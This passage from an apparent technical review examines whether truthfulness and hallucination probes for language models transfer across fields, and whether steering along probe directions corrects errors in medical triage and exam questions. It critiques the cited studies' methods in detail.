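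The classifiers had a mean AUROC of 0.783 when tested on the field they were fitted on. When tested on a different field, they averaged 0.563, not far above chance. The gap was at least 0.16 in every model. The table compares the classifier fitted on general knowledge with each field's own, averaged over the five models.

| Field | Task | Answer format | Field's own classifier | General-knowledge classifier |
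|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Trivia questions | Free text | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Law | Identify a case's holding | Five options | 0.796 | 0.582 |
| Finance | Judge the sentiment of a sentence | Three labels | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Science | School science questions | Four options | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Morality | Judge an action | Two labels | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Code | Detect a vulnerability | Two labels | 0.585 | 0.510 |

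Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different fields of knowledge involve different neurons when a model hallucinates. The drop in performance is real, but I doubt that it measures the effect of the field. The answer format changes along with the field, so a classifier that moves from trivia to law also moves from free text to a choice of five options. The study also counts any wrong label as a hallucination. Calling a neutral sentence about a company "positive" is a classification error, which is different from inventing a revenue figure. Similarly, choosing the wrong holding from a list has little in common with making up a case such as "Himmelstein v. Comcast".

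Transfer is best between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both fields rely on structured logical reasoning. A simpler explanation seems to be that they are the only two fields with ordinary multiple-choice questions. Morality and code share a two-label format and hardly transfer (0.530 and 0.508), but this is weak evidence against the format explanation because the code classifier barely works even on code, which left little signal to transfer.

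Some individual results fall well below 0.5. On one model, the classifier fitted on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, meaning that it mostly ranked wrong answers as safer than right ones. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as a sign that neurons linked to errors in one field are linked to correct answers in another. Alternatively, a classifier on a two-label task could partly learn which label the model chose. If most errors on one task are a mistaken "yes" and most errors on another are a mistaken "no", its ranking would reverse. The test samples were also small, at 26 to 264 answers each. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 26 moral questions, the general-knowledge classifier outscored the one fitted on morality, by 0.876 to 0.805.

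Differences in which neurons the classifiers select are also hard to interpret. When Vaddi and Vaddi refitted a classifier on the same field with a different random seed, the overlap between the two sets of neurons averaged only 0.467, on a scale where 1 means identical. Many neurons carry similar information, so a method that keeps only a few selects among them somewhat arbitrarily. The same caution applies to Azizian and colleagues' finding that sparse probes for different datasets used mostly different parts of the activation.

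### Changing the topic and changing the format

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on format in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 50 questions in ARC, the school science test that Vaddi and Vaddi also used, and used it to choose among the given answers in other tests. The baseline was choosing the answer with the highest probability. On world history questions from MMLU, the science direction beat this baseline by 13.5 points in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 22.4 in Gemma-2-2B, so it still worked on a different topic. In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, it gained only 6.8 points on history and lost 4.4 on chemistry.

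The direction stopped helping when the format changed. A model wrote five answers to each of a set of TriviaQA questions, and the answers chosen using the ARC direction were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's most probable answers. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the result to the mismatch between short, tidy options and free text. This explanation fits the history result, but they did not test the obvious remedy of fitting the direction on free text. Most users of a medical or legal chatbot will want free text, but most labelled specialist questions are multiple-choice.

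The same study gives a reason not to rely on the angle alone. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for ARC and for MMLU's school biology questions had a cosine below 0.16. Yet the ARC direction improved accuracy on the biology questions by about 20 points, while the direction fitted on biology gave no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the biology set, which was small and contained many borderline questions. A noisy direction will have a low cosine with almost everything, including the direction it was meant to estimate. A specialist team with few labelled cases could easily reject a general direction because its own direction is noisy.

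Results on TruthfulQA differed from those on the factual tests. The ARC direction raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points in the three small models, compared with 38 to 45 points for a direction fitted on TruthfulQA itself. Part of that advantage may come from wording cues in TruthfulQA's answers, but the gap still casts doubt on the standard practice of fitting a direction on TruthfulQA to improve factual accuracy.

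### The case for a shared direction

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, agree that probes often fail to transfer but deny that this rules out a general direction. A probe fitted on one kind of text may pick up both a general signal and signals specific to that text, and the specific ones may fail elsewhere.

One study used true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is an empirical fact, and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is a fictional one. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted on any one type worked well on the others. Probes did not transfer to sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, but a probe for literal truth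 should fail that test because true statements are labelled as lies.

A single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues then removed that probe's direction from the activations, fitted another joint probe to what was left, and repeated this. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the set. After removing the shared directions, they could still fit a probe that worked on one set and was close to chance on the rest. General and specific directions therefore both exist, at least for these statements.

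Ying and colleagues also argue that ordinary cosine similarity makes probes look more different than they are, because it treats all dimensions equally even though activations vary a great deal along some and hardly at all along most. In their data, fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192 account for the variation. Two probes that differ only where the activations barely vary will rank answers in nearly the same way.

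Their alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, gives more weight to the dimensions that vary:

similarity = (*w*ₐᵀ Σ *w*ᵦ) / √[(*w*ₐᵀ Σ *w*ₐ)(*w*ᵦᵀ Σ *w*ᵦ)].

Here *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test-set activations, which shows how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same texts.

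For example, suppose activations consist of two uncorrelated numbers, the first with a variance of 9 and the second with a variance of 1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is zero. The new measure gives (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8, because the outputs of both probes depend mainly on the first number, and both probes give it the same weight.

Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, calculating it requires a probe fitted on labelled examples from the target field, and anyone with those examples can test directly whether the general probe transfers. The measure explains how well a probe transfers, but a hospital would still need to label examples to use it.

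It is also less suited to steering. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026), a follow-up on the same measure, gives a theory of why the relationship is nearly linear and lists conditions under which it breaks down: unequal numbers of true and false examples, weak separation between them, and directions computed as a difference of means. Inference-time intervention adds this last kind of direction to a model. Steering also moves dimensions that normally vary little. In the two-number example, steering along (1, 1) moves both numbers equally far, but relative to its normal spread, the second moves three times as much as the first. Two probes can therefore be nearly interchangeable as detectors but quite different as steering vectors. For steering, it makes sense to compute the ordinary cosine too, using the vectors that will be added.

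### Why the results disagree

The new measure may explain some of the low cosines that Azizian and colleagues found, but not their main result, the fall in AUROC. They measured that fall directly, so it does not depend on how the directions are compared.

The two studies also labelled different things. Ying and colleagues labelled simple statements, mostly written by another model, Gemini 3 Pro, and their probes scored above 0.95 within each set. Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers, many of them to hard questions. If the model never learned a fact, its activations cannot mark the right answer as true. They may still contain signs of uncertainty, but uncertainty about a sum could plausibly look different from uncertainty about a protein.

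Format probably contributes as well. Most of Ying and colleagues' statements appear in the same short exchange, where a user asks for a fact and the assistant states one. The same model wrote the false versions of most statements using the same few methods, including adding "not" and swapping in a wrong name. Any traces this left would help a probe transfer. Model size is a less convincing explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B showed much the same pattern as the 70-billion-parameter model.

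In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on plain statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then tested them on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from MMLU and TriviaQA. The TriviaQA answers were the model's own, as in Azizian and colleagues' study, and the probes still separated right from wrong better than chance. Keeping only the answers that one probe accepted raised accuracy from 55% to 64% but discarded a fifth of them. On MMLU, these probes generally outperformed probes trained on MMLU itself, much as the ARC direction outperformed the one fitted on biology. Clean, simple examples may therefore give a better direction than messy ones from the target field.

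Bao and colleagues also found that consistency depends on the model. Probes fitted on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. Much of the early work on steering used models no stronger than Llama-2-7B, so the transfer failures found there may not all apply to newer models.

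The papers disagree less about joint training than their titles suggest. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every dataset they tested it on. Azizian and colleagues' mixed probe came close to the specialised ones when its training data included the target dataset, but failed when they left that dataset out. Both results favour including the target field in the fitting data.

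These studies don't settle how well a general direction will work in medicine, law or finance. BioASQ is the only biomedical set that any of them reports separately, and a general-fact probe did not carry over to it. Bao and colleagues report only a single average across all MMLU subjects. The finance evidence comes mainly from tests on the sentiment of single sentences. Dividing the problem by field may not even be the right approach, since Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found that moving to another medical dataset hurt a probe more than moving to another specialty.

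### Layer, type of task and instructions

Some apparent failures to transfer come from the test setup. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varies the layer, the task and the prompt separately, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Most of its detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

Researchers fitted a probe at each layer on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false sentences of this kind almost perfectly. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence. A researcher who tested only layer 8 would therefore conclude that the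 model has no general truth direction, but might conclude the opposite from layer 20 alone.

Probe performance depended on the type of task, even when the facts were the same. Probes did well on sentences about one or two cities but much worse when the sentence required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe fitted on the counting sentences reached 0.82, but one fitted on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes for arithmetic emerged in later layers than probes for simple facts, and that they got worse as the sums gained more steps.

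Many specialist questions combine facts in this way. For example, whether a patient can take a drug at a given dose may depend on weight, kidney function and two other prescriptions. A direction that transfers to "Should patients take ainovirine with food?" could still fail on the dosing question, even if the model knows every relevant fact. However, the counting sentences were longer than the simple ones, so length may account for part of the drop.

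Adding "Is the following correct?" before simple factual sentences produced a probe direction almost at right angles to the one fitted without the question. Directions fitted under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another, so whether the prompt included a request for a judgement mattered more than its wording. Instructions also improved transfer in some cases. A probe fitted on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts without instructions but reached 0.96 with them.

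A fair version of the hospital's test would therefore compare several layers and use the same prompt for both sets, preferably the one the finished system will use. If the prompts differ, a low score in the transfer matrix might only mean that one set came with instructions and the other did not.

### From reading a direction to pushing along it

A probe only has to find a feature that varies with the truth, but steering also requires the model's later layers to use that feature to predict the next word. Two of the studies tested this second requirement separately.

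Ying and colleagues added their general and specific directions to Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on 1,024 factual questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. On average, the specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05, which improves the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, even though it was the better detector across different kinds of statement. Ying and colleagues suspect the general direction mixed factual truth with sycophancy, which these questions don't involve. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and very small where it favoured the wrong one and a correction would be useful.

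Vaddi and Vaddi used classifiers to select neurons that predicted errors fairly well within a field. They then switched these neurons off and counted the errors on 200 questions per field in three models. The error rate within the neurons' own field changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the neurons' activity had no significant effect either.

Steering may therefore fail despite a good score in the transfer matrix, or work despite a bad one. In three of the five models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, the directions for TruthfulQA and MMLU biology were nearly at right angles. Yet Li and colleagues' vectors, fitted on TruthfulQA, improved LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on MMLU. The two studies used different models and methods, so their results do not contradict each other, but they are a reason not to abandon a direction because of its angle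 alone.

Direct comparisons of probing and steering are still rare. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes one, but computes and tests its truthfulness directions only on TruthfulQA. It also measures steering by the margin between answers, which can change without altering the answer the model gives. A hospital could use the probe test, which takes little compute, to choose which directions and layers to try first. It would then have to steer the model on medical questions and check which answers change.

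## Counting corrected and newly broken answers on medical cases

A steering test on medical questions should record whether each answer goes from wrong to right (a correction) or from right to wrong (damage). The change in accuracy shows only the number of corrections minus the number of broken answers. Suppose an unsteered model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. One vector corrects 5 answers and breaks none, while another corrects 25 and breaks 20. Both raise accuracy to 65%, but the second breaks a third of the originally correct answers, including some that a hospital may have checked and come to rely on.

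If the model is right on a share *a* of the questions, and steering corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and breaks a share *d* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

c(1 − a) − da.

A vector that corrects 18% of errors and breaks 3% of right answers would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 57.5%. The same rates would lower a better model's accuracy from 90% to 89.1%, because that model starts with nine right answers for every wrong one. Such mixed effects are common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which vectors that helped on average had no effect or a harmful one on some inputs.

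Corrections can also be accidental. When a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, almost any disturbance can change which one it picks, and some of those changes will be corrections. Researchers therefore need a random-direction control, which repeats the test with a random vector at the same strength. If the random vector corrects as many answers as the fitted one, the corrections can't be attributed to the fitted direction.

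### Four ways to correct missed hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, counted both corrected and newly broken answers in medical triage, where a model reads a message and decides whether the patient needs urgent attention. They used 400 cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as an allergic reaction, a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged every case and settled disagreements by consensus.

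The models replied in free text, and a program searched the replies for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". By this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose open-weight model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless messages. The other model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts. It detected 51 hazards (35%) and raised 78 false alarms.

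Probes on Qwen's activations distinguished hazards from harmless messages far better than its replies did. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the replies' 45% detection rate from this figure and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. But AUROC measures how well a probe ranks hazards above harmless messages, while a detection rate depends on the threshold for flagging a hazard, so the difference between them has no clear meaning.

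The mix of cases may also inflate the probe's score. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless messages were real. A classifier that could only tell physician-written messages from real ones would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.83 without any medical knowledge. Probes at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, already scored 0.96. Qwen's activations separate the hazards from the harmless messages in this dataset, but some of that separation may come from writing style.

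Basu and colleagues tried four methods of correction:

- In Steerling, they overwrote the values of 20 concepts associated with the type of hazard.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, and set 20 hazard-related features to the level typical of detected hazards.
- They added a vector at Qwen's layer 22, which they call activation patching.
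- They added a "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23.

The last two methods are nearly the same. In both, the vector is the mean activation on detected hazards minus the mean activation on missed hazards, scaled to length 1. The truthfulness directions discussed so far instead compare true answers with false ones.

| Method | Strength | Missed hazards corrected | Detections broken | Random control (corrected / broken) |
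|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts switched off (Steerling) | – | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 / 29 |
| Autoencoder features (Qwen) | 1 or 2 × typical level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 / 0 |
| Vector at layer 22 (Qwen) | 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | not reported |
| Vector at layer 22 (Qwen) | 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Vector at layer 23 (Qwen) | 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 / 7 |
| Vector at layer 23 (Qwen) | 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

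The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written cases. Concept steering lost more correct detections than it gained, and steering random concepts produced slightly more corrections than steering the chosen ones. Surprisingly, concept steering performed best with the hazard concepts switched off.

The autoencoder method changed none of the answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change in activations. A fault in the set-up could also explain the result, because the method replaces the layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximate copy of them, which would normally alter at least a few answers.

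The vector at layer 23 gave the best result. At strength 10, it raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, or 56% of the total, but 60 of the 79 original misses remained. At strength 1, which Basu and colleagues call standard, it produced no gain. The label "standard" doesn't mean much here, because a strength of 1 is a push of length 1, which could be tiny compared with the activations. Inference-time intervention instead scales its push to the normal spread of the activations.

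Even the changes at strength 1 may not come from steering. Basu and colleagues sampled the original replies with some randomness (a temperature of 1), but had the steered model always choose the most probable next token. They counted changes from the 65 detections and 79 misses in the original replies, so switching the sampling method could have changed some answers by itself. That might explain why two fitted vectors and a random one each changed between 10 and 14 answers, correcting exactly as many as it broke.

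### How far to trust the best result

Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same 65 detections and 79 misses they used to count its effects, and they describe no held-out cases for this test. They also tried five strengths on those cases. With only 144 cases and 3,584 dimensions, a difference of means picks up a good deal of noise from the particular messages, so the vector would probably do less well on new ones. They were more careful elsewhere in the study, where they cross-validated the probes and left out each case in turn when choosing concepts for that case.

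The best result, at strength 10, also has no random-direction control because the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at that strength. At strength 5, the random vector corrected 3 misses and broke 9 detections, a net loss of 6, while the fitted vector had a net gain of 10. The gain at strength 10 is therefore unlikely to have come only from disturbing the model's activations, but it is uncertain how much the fitted direction contributed.

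A larger problem is that the program scored replies with a keyword list that did not match Qwen's frequent third-person phrasing, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined list, Qwen's baseline detection rate rose from 0.451 to 0.729, or from 65 hazards to 105. For about 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed, the model had therefore recommended urgent action in words that the original list did not match.

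Basu and colleagues argue that this does not bias their estimates of the steering effect, since the same program was used to score the steered and unsteered replies. I'm not convinced, because if steering changed "contact the patient's healthcare provider" to "call your doctor", the program would count a correction even though the advice was the same. The fitting data have the same flaw. About half of the "missed" group may be detections worded differently, so the vector could partly represent a way of addressing the reader. Basu and colleagues give no steered results with the refined list, so we don't know how many of the 19 corrections were real.

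They also report steered results only for the hazards, not for the 256 harmless messages. A model that raised the alarm on every message would detect every hazard, so a gain in detections means little without the number of false alarms. Steering could well produce false alarms on harmless messages here. The program found an alarm in every reply in the "detected" group, while about half of the replies in the "missed" group contained none, even by the refined list. The steering vector is the difference between these groups, so it probably includes some of the difference between raising an alarm and staying silent.

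Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found that a steering vector can correct one kind of answer while breaking another. Their model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to judge whether one statement followed from another ("entailment") or contradicted it. It defaulted to "entailment", so it got nearly all the entailment questions right and every contradiction wrong. The researchers built a vector from the difference between successes and failures. When they applied it only to the contradictions, accuracy on them rose to 100%. When they applied it to 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly labelled 298 of them "contradiction". Adding a constant to the score of the desired label worked just as well as the vector, which suggests that the vector had changed the model's preferred label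 and not its reasoning.

Yuan and Vlachos expect this problem in any two-way classification where the failures fall in one class, as missed hazards do. Their results are not entirely consistent. They write that no strength avoided the damage, but their table lists perfect accuracy at strengths between 0.25 and 1, even without restricting the vector to contradictions. Weaker steering may therefore be safer than their main result implies. One remedy they propose is to balance the classes before computing the vector. For triage, that would mean adding correctly dismissed harmless messages to the successes and false alarms to the failures.

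Making a model more likely to raise an alarm can still be useful. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) treats triage as a trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary alarms, and finds that plain-language instructions about the relative importance of these two errors can shift capable models along it. But if steering only shifts a model along the same trade-off, the model is no better at telling hazards from harmless messages.

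### What the rates mean for 1,000 messages

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, 60 of which contain a hazard, the same 6% share as in the real Medicaid messages. At its detection rate without steering, Qwen finds about 27 of the hazards and misses 33. Steering at strength 10 corrects 24% of the misses, which adds 8 detections, and breaks 6% of the original detections, which loses 2. The steered model therefore finds 33 hazards and misses 27.

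The unsteered model correctly dismisses 84.4% of the 940 harmless messages (its specificity) and raises false alarms on the other 147. No one has published the steered model's specificity, so the table assumes either that it stays the same or that it falls by two percentage points.

| | Unsteered | Steered, same specificity | Steered, specificity two points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 27 | 33 | 33 |
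| Hazards missed | 33 | 27 | 27 |
| False alarms | 147 | 147 | 166 |
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 82.6% | 80.7% |

A two-point fall adds 19 false alarms, about three for each extra hazard found. Accuracy drops below its original level even though the model finds more hazards, because harmless messages are much more common. Most clinics would probably accept this trade-off, since the unsteered model already raises more than five false alarms for every hazard it finds.

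A larger fall in specificity would be harder to justify. The unsteered model leaves 826 messages unflagged, including 33 hazards. If staff checked these messages at random, they would have to review about 144 harmless ones to find six more hazards. If steering lowered specificity by 15 points, it would be no better than this random check. *PSEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting reports of patient-safety incidents, also warns that a high rate of false alarms overwhelms safety managers and quickly makes an automated assistant less useful.

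The example uses pooled rates, which may not apply to a real clinic. On the 200 real messages, Qwen found 3 of the 12 hazards and raised 18 false alarms, though 12 hazards are too few for a reliable detection rate. With the refined keyword list and the pooled cases, the unsteered model would find about 44 of the 60 hazards, leaving about 16 for steering to correct.

### Steering on medical examination and research questions

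Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, ran a broader test but reported the results in less detail. They used three models adapted to medicine (BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B) and one general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The examination questions came from MedMCQA and MedQA. The questions about research papers came from PubMedQA, which has one set labelled by experts and a much larger set generated automatically. The study sorts answers into correct and hallucinated, so it seems to count every wrong answer as a hallucination.

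For each model, they fitted a probe to the neurons of one layer to predict whether the answer would be wrong. On all four datasets combined, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.77 for PMC-LLaMA to 0.86 for Llama. Pooling the datasets makes prediction easier because their error rates differ widely. Meditron, for example, got 74% of MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of the automatically generated PubMedQA questions. The published counts imply that a detector that knew only which dataset each question came from would score 0.77 on Meditron, compared with the probe's 0.80. On Llama, the same detector would score 0.67, compared with the probe's 0.86, so Llama's probe clearly picked up more than the dataset.

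Tests within and between datasets avoid this problem. The full results for Llama, the strongest of the four models, are as follows:

| Detector fitted on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, generated | PubMedQA, expert-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.859 | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.630 |
| MedQA | 0.821 | 0.785 | 0.695 | 0.608 |
| PubMedQA, generated | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.974 | 0.709 |
| PubMedQA, expert-labelled | 0.555 | 0.543 | 0.903 | 0.834 |

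The next table averages the AUROCs for all four models. "Exam" covers MedMCQA and MedQA, and "research" covers the two PubMedQA sets.

| Model | Same dataset | Exam to other exam | Exam to research | Research to exam | Research to other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Meditron | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
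| Llama-3.1 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Detectors fitted on research questions were close to useless on examination questions in every model, although both kinds of question are medical. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method fitted on "medical data" will suit its own questions. Llama's detectors transferred best, perhaps because Llama knew more of the answers. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA got about three-quarters of the MedQA questions wrong, which is roughly the error rate of random guessing on a four-option test.

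For the steering test, Vankadaru and colleagues computed their directions on 80% of the data and measured the effects on the rest. They tried changing the neurons that seemed most closely linked to errors, steering along a difference-of-means direction, and steering along the main direction of variation in the activations. Their controls included random neurons, unrelated directions and a steering strength of zero.

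Targeted steering showed no statistically significant benefit over the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on the study's measure, and steering random neurons changed it by 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so any advantage of the selected neurons is very small. Increasing the steering strength did not make correct answers more likely.

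Some of the 16 comparisons had so few errors that they were unlikely to show a benefit from steering. Llama made only 89 errors on the automatically generated PubMedQA questions, which leaves about 18 in the held-out fifth. Vankadaru and colleagues acknowledge that several comparisons on this dataset had too few errors. The most informative comparison is probably Llama on MedQA, where the model answered 71% of the questions correctly and there were roughly 600 held-out errors. Steering brought no significant benefit there either.

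The number of answers that steering corrected or broke is not reported. The small overall effect suggests that steering changed few answers, but it could also have corrected and broken many in similar numbers. A hospital would need to know which happened, because steering with no effect only wastes effort, but newly broken answers put patients at risk.

Both studies computed their directions from medical cases, and Basu and colleagues tested on the same cases, so the weak results are not failures of transfer from general questions to medicine. Other medical work is also limited as evidence on such transfer. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) fits its directions on MedQA training questions, and *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (2026) takes its vectors from correct and incorrect clinical reasoning.

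### Applying a general direction unchanged

To test transfer directly, researchers would fit a steering direction on general questions, apply it unchanged in medicine, law or finance, and count how many answers it corrects and how many it newly breaks, compared with a random control direction. Few published tests come close to this, and none of those described here meets all the conditions.

Most transfer tests cover only general knowledge. Cheng and colleagues concluded from gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA that their vectors, fitted on TruthfulQA, capture general features of truth. *LinEAS* (2025), which also fits its steering on TruthfulQA, uses MMLU to check for overfitting. As with inference-time intervention, an overall MMLU score is weak evidence of performance on the test's medical and legal subjects.

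The nearest evidence for law and finance comes from Vaddi and Vaddi, who also changed neurons selected in one field while the model answered questions from another. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate in other fields by an average of 0.01 percentage points, and tripling their activity changed it by 0.42, neither of which was statistically significant. This is weak evidence about transfer, because the same neurons had no significant effect in their own field. The averages also cover all pairs of fields, so they do not show the effect on law or finance separately.

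Detection has transferred between specialist fields in at least one case. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that uses activations during step-by-step reasoning to trigger searches. The researchers fitted it on medical questions and applied it unchanged to 1,101 law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy was 42.2% with an average of 2.4 searches per question. Another method reached 40.0% with 4.5 searches, and accuracy without searching was 28.5%. The law test did not include searches at random moments, so it is unclear how much the probe's timing contributed. The corrections came from retrieved documents, not from changing the activations.

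The closest match to a general-to-medical steering test is a small experiment by Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*. Their method, TruthProbe, does not add a direction. It fits a probe to each attention head, treats the probe's accuracy as the head's score, and multiplies the head's output by

g = 1 + λ × (normalised score),

where λ sets the strength. Heads with high scores gain influence, and in the version that centres the scores on zero, heads with below-average scores lose some.

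Choi and colleagues computed the scores on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 292 general-knowledge examples that each contained a passage, a question and a true or false answer. They then applied the scores to LLaVA-Med, a medical model descended from Mistral that can also read images. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on 500 questions about CT scans from a COVID-19 dataset rose from 48.8% to 55.0%, a net gain of 31 correct answers. This gain would be statistically significant unless steering had switched about half of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

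This result is encouraging, particularly since the general examples contained only text. But the researchers do not report how many correct answers the method made wrong, and they did not test random scaling of the heads as a control in this experiment. In their tests on ordinary photographs, random scaling slightly lowered accuracy, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gain on CT scans.

Some of the improvement may also come from better-formatted answers rather than greater medical accuracy. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday images, TruthProbe raised one model's score from 11.4% to 46.9%, while two other models improved by less than two points. The first model's low starting score suggests that it was not answering in the expected format, and that TruthProbe mainly fixed this. The same could be true of some of the 31 extra answers on CT scans. Checking which answers changed,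 and how, would show whether it is.

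## Why an error that can be detected may not be correctable

In the triage study and the study of medical neurons, steering largely failed to correct errors that probes had detected. A probe can detect an error from any pattern in the activations that tends to accompany it, but steering corrects the error only if shifting the activations along the chosen direction improves the answer.

Suppose a model often makes mistakes about drugs that are rare in its training data, such as ainovirine, and its activations encode how familiar each drug's name is. A probe for familiarity will predict errors well, but steering the activations towards "familiar" may only make the wrong answer sound more confident. Knowing that an answer is wrong also doesn't identify the right one. On an exam question with five options, ruling out one wrong answer still leaves four options.

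### Good probe directions can be poor steering directions

Even when activations contain a truth signal, the best direction for detecting it may be a poor one for steering. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is a truth signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the noise, so the ideal probe has weights (1, −1). But true and false answers differ on average only in the first number, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights changes the second number as much as the first, although the second contains no truth signal.

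Sadeghi and Becker measured this effect in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, using three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary within the true and false groups, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, as the ideal probe does above. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For steering towards truth, the order reversed. The best probe direction changed the margin between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did, at strengths that disturbed ordinary text equally.

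Whether steering works also depends on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a probe that was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, but steering at the early layers had no effect on the model's answers.

### Medical errors that the model usually avoids

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Ming Liu of Amazon studied errors that steering should have had a good chance of correcting. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 10,178 medical exam questions from MedQA ten times each, reasoning step by step. When at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", and these made up 31% of all wrong answers. The definition also requires more than 200 tokens of reasoning, but over 99% of wrong answers meet that condition. In practice, the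 label therefore means an error on a question the model usually gets right, which missing knowledge is unlikely to explain.

Probes detected overthinking errors moderately well. One probe distinguished them from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, though always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%. Another distinguished them from right answers with 81.5% accuracy.

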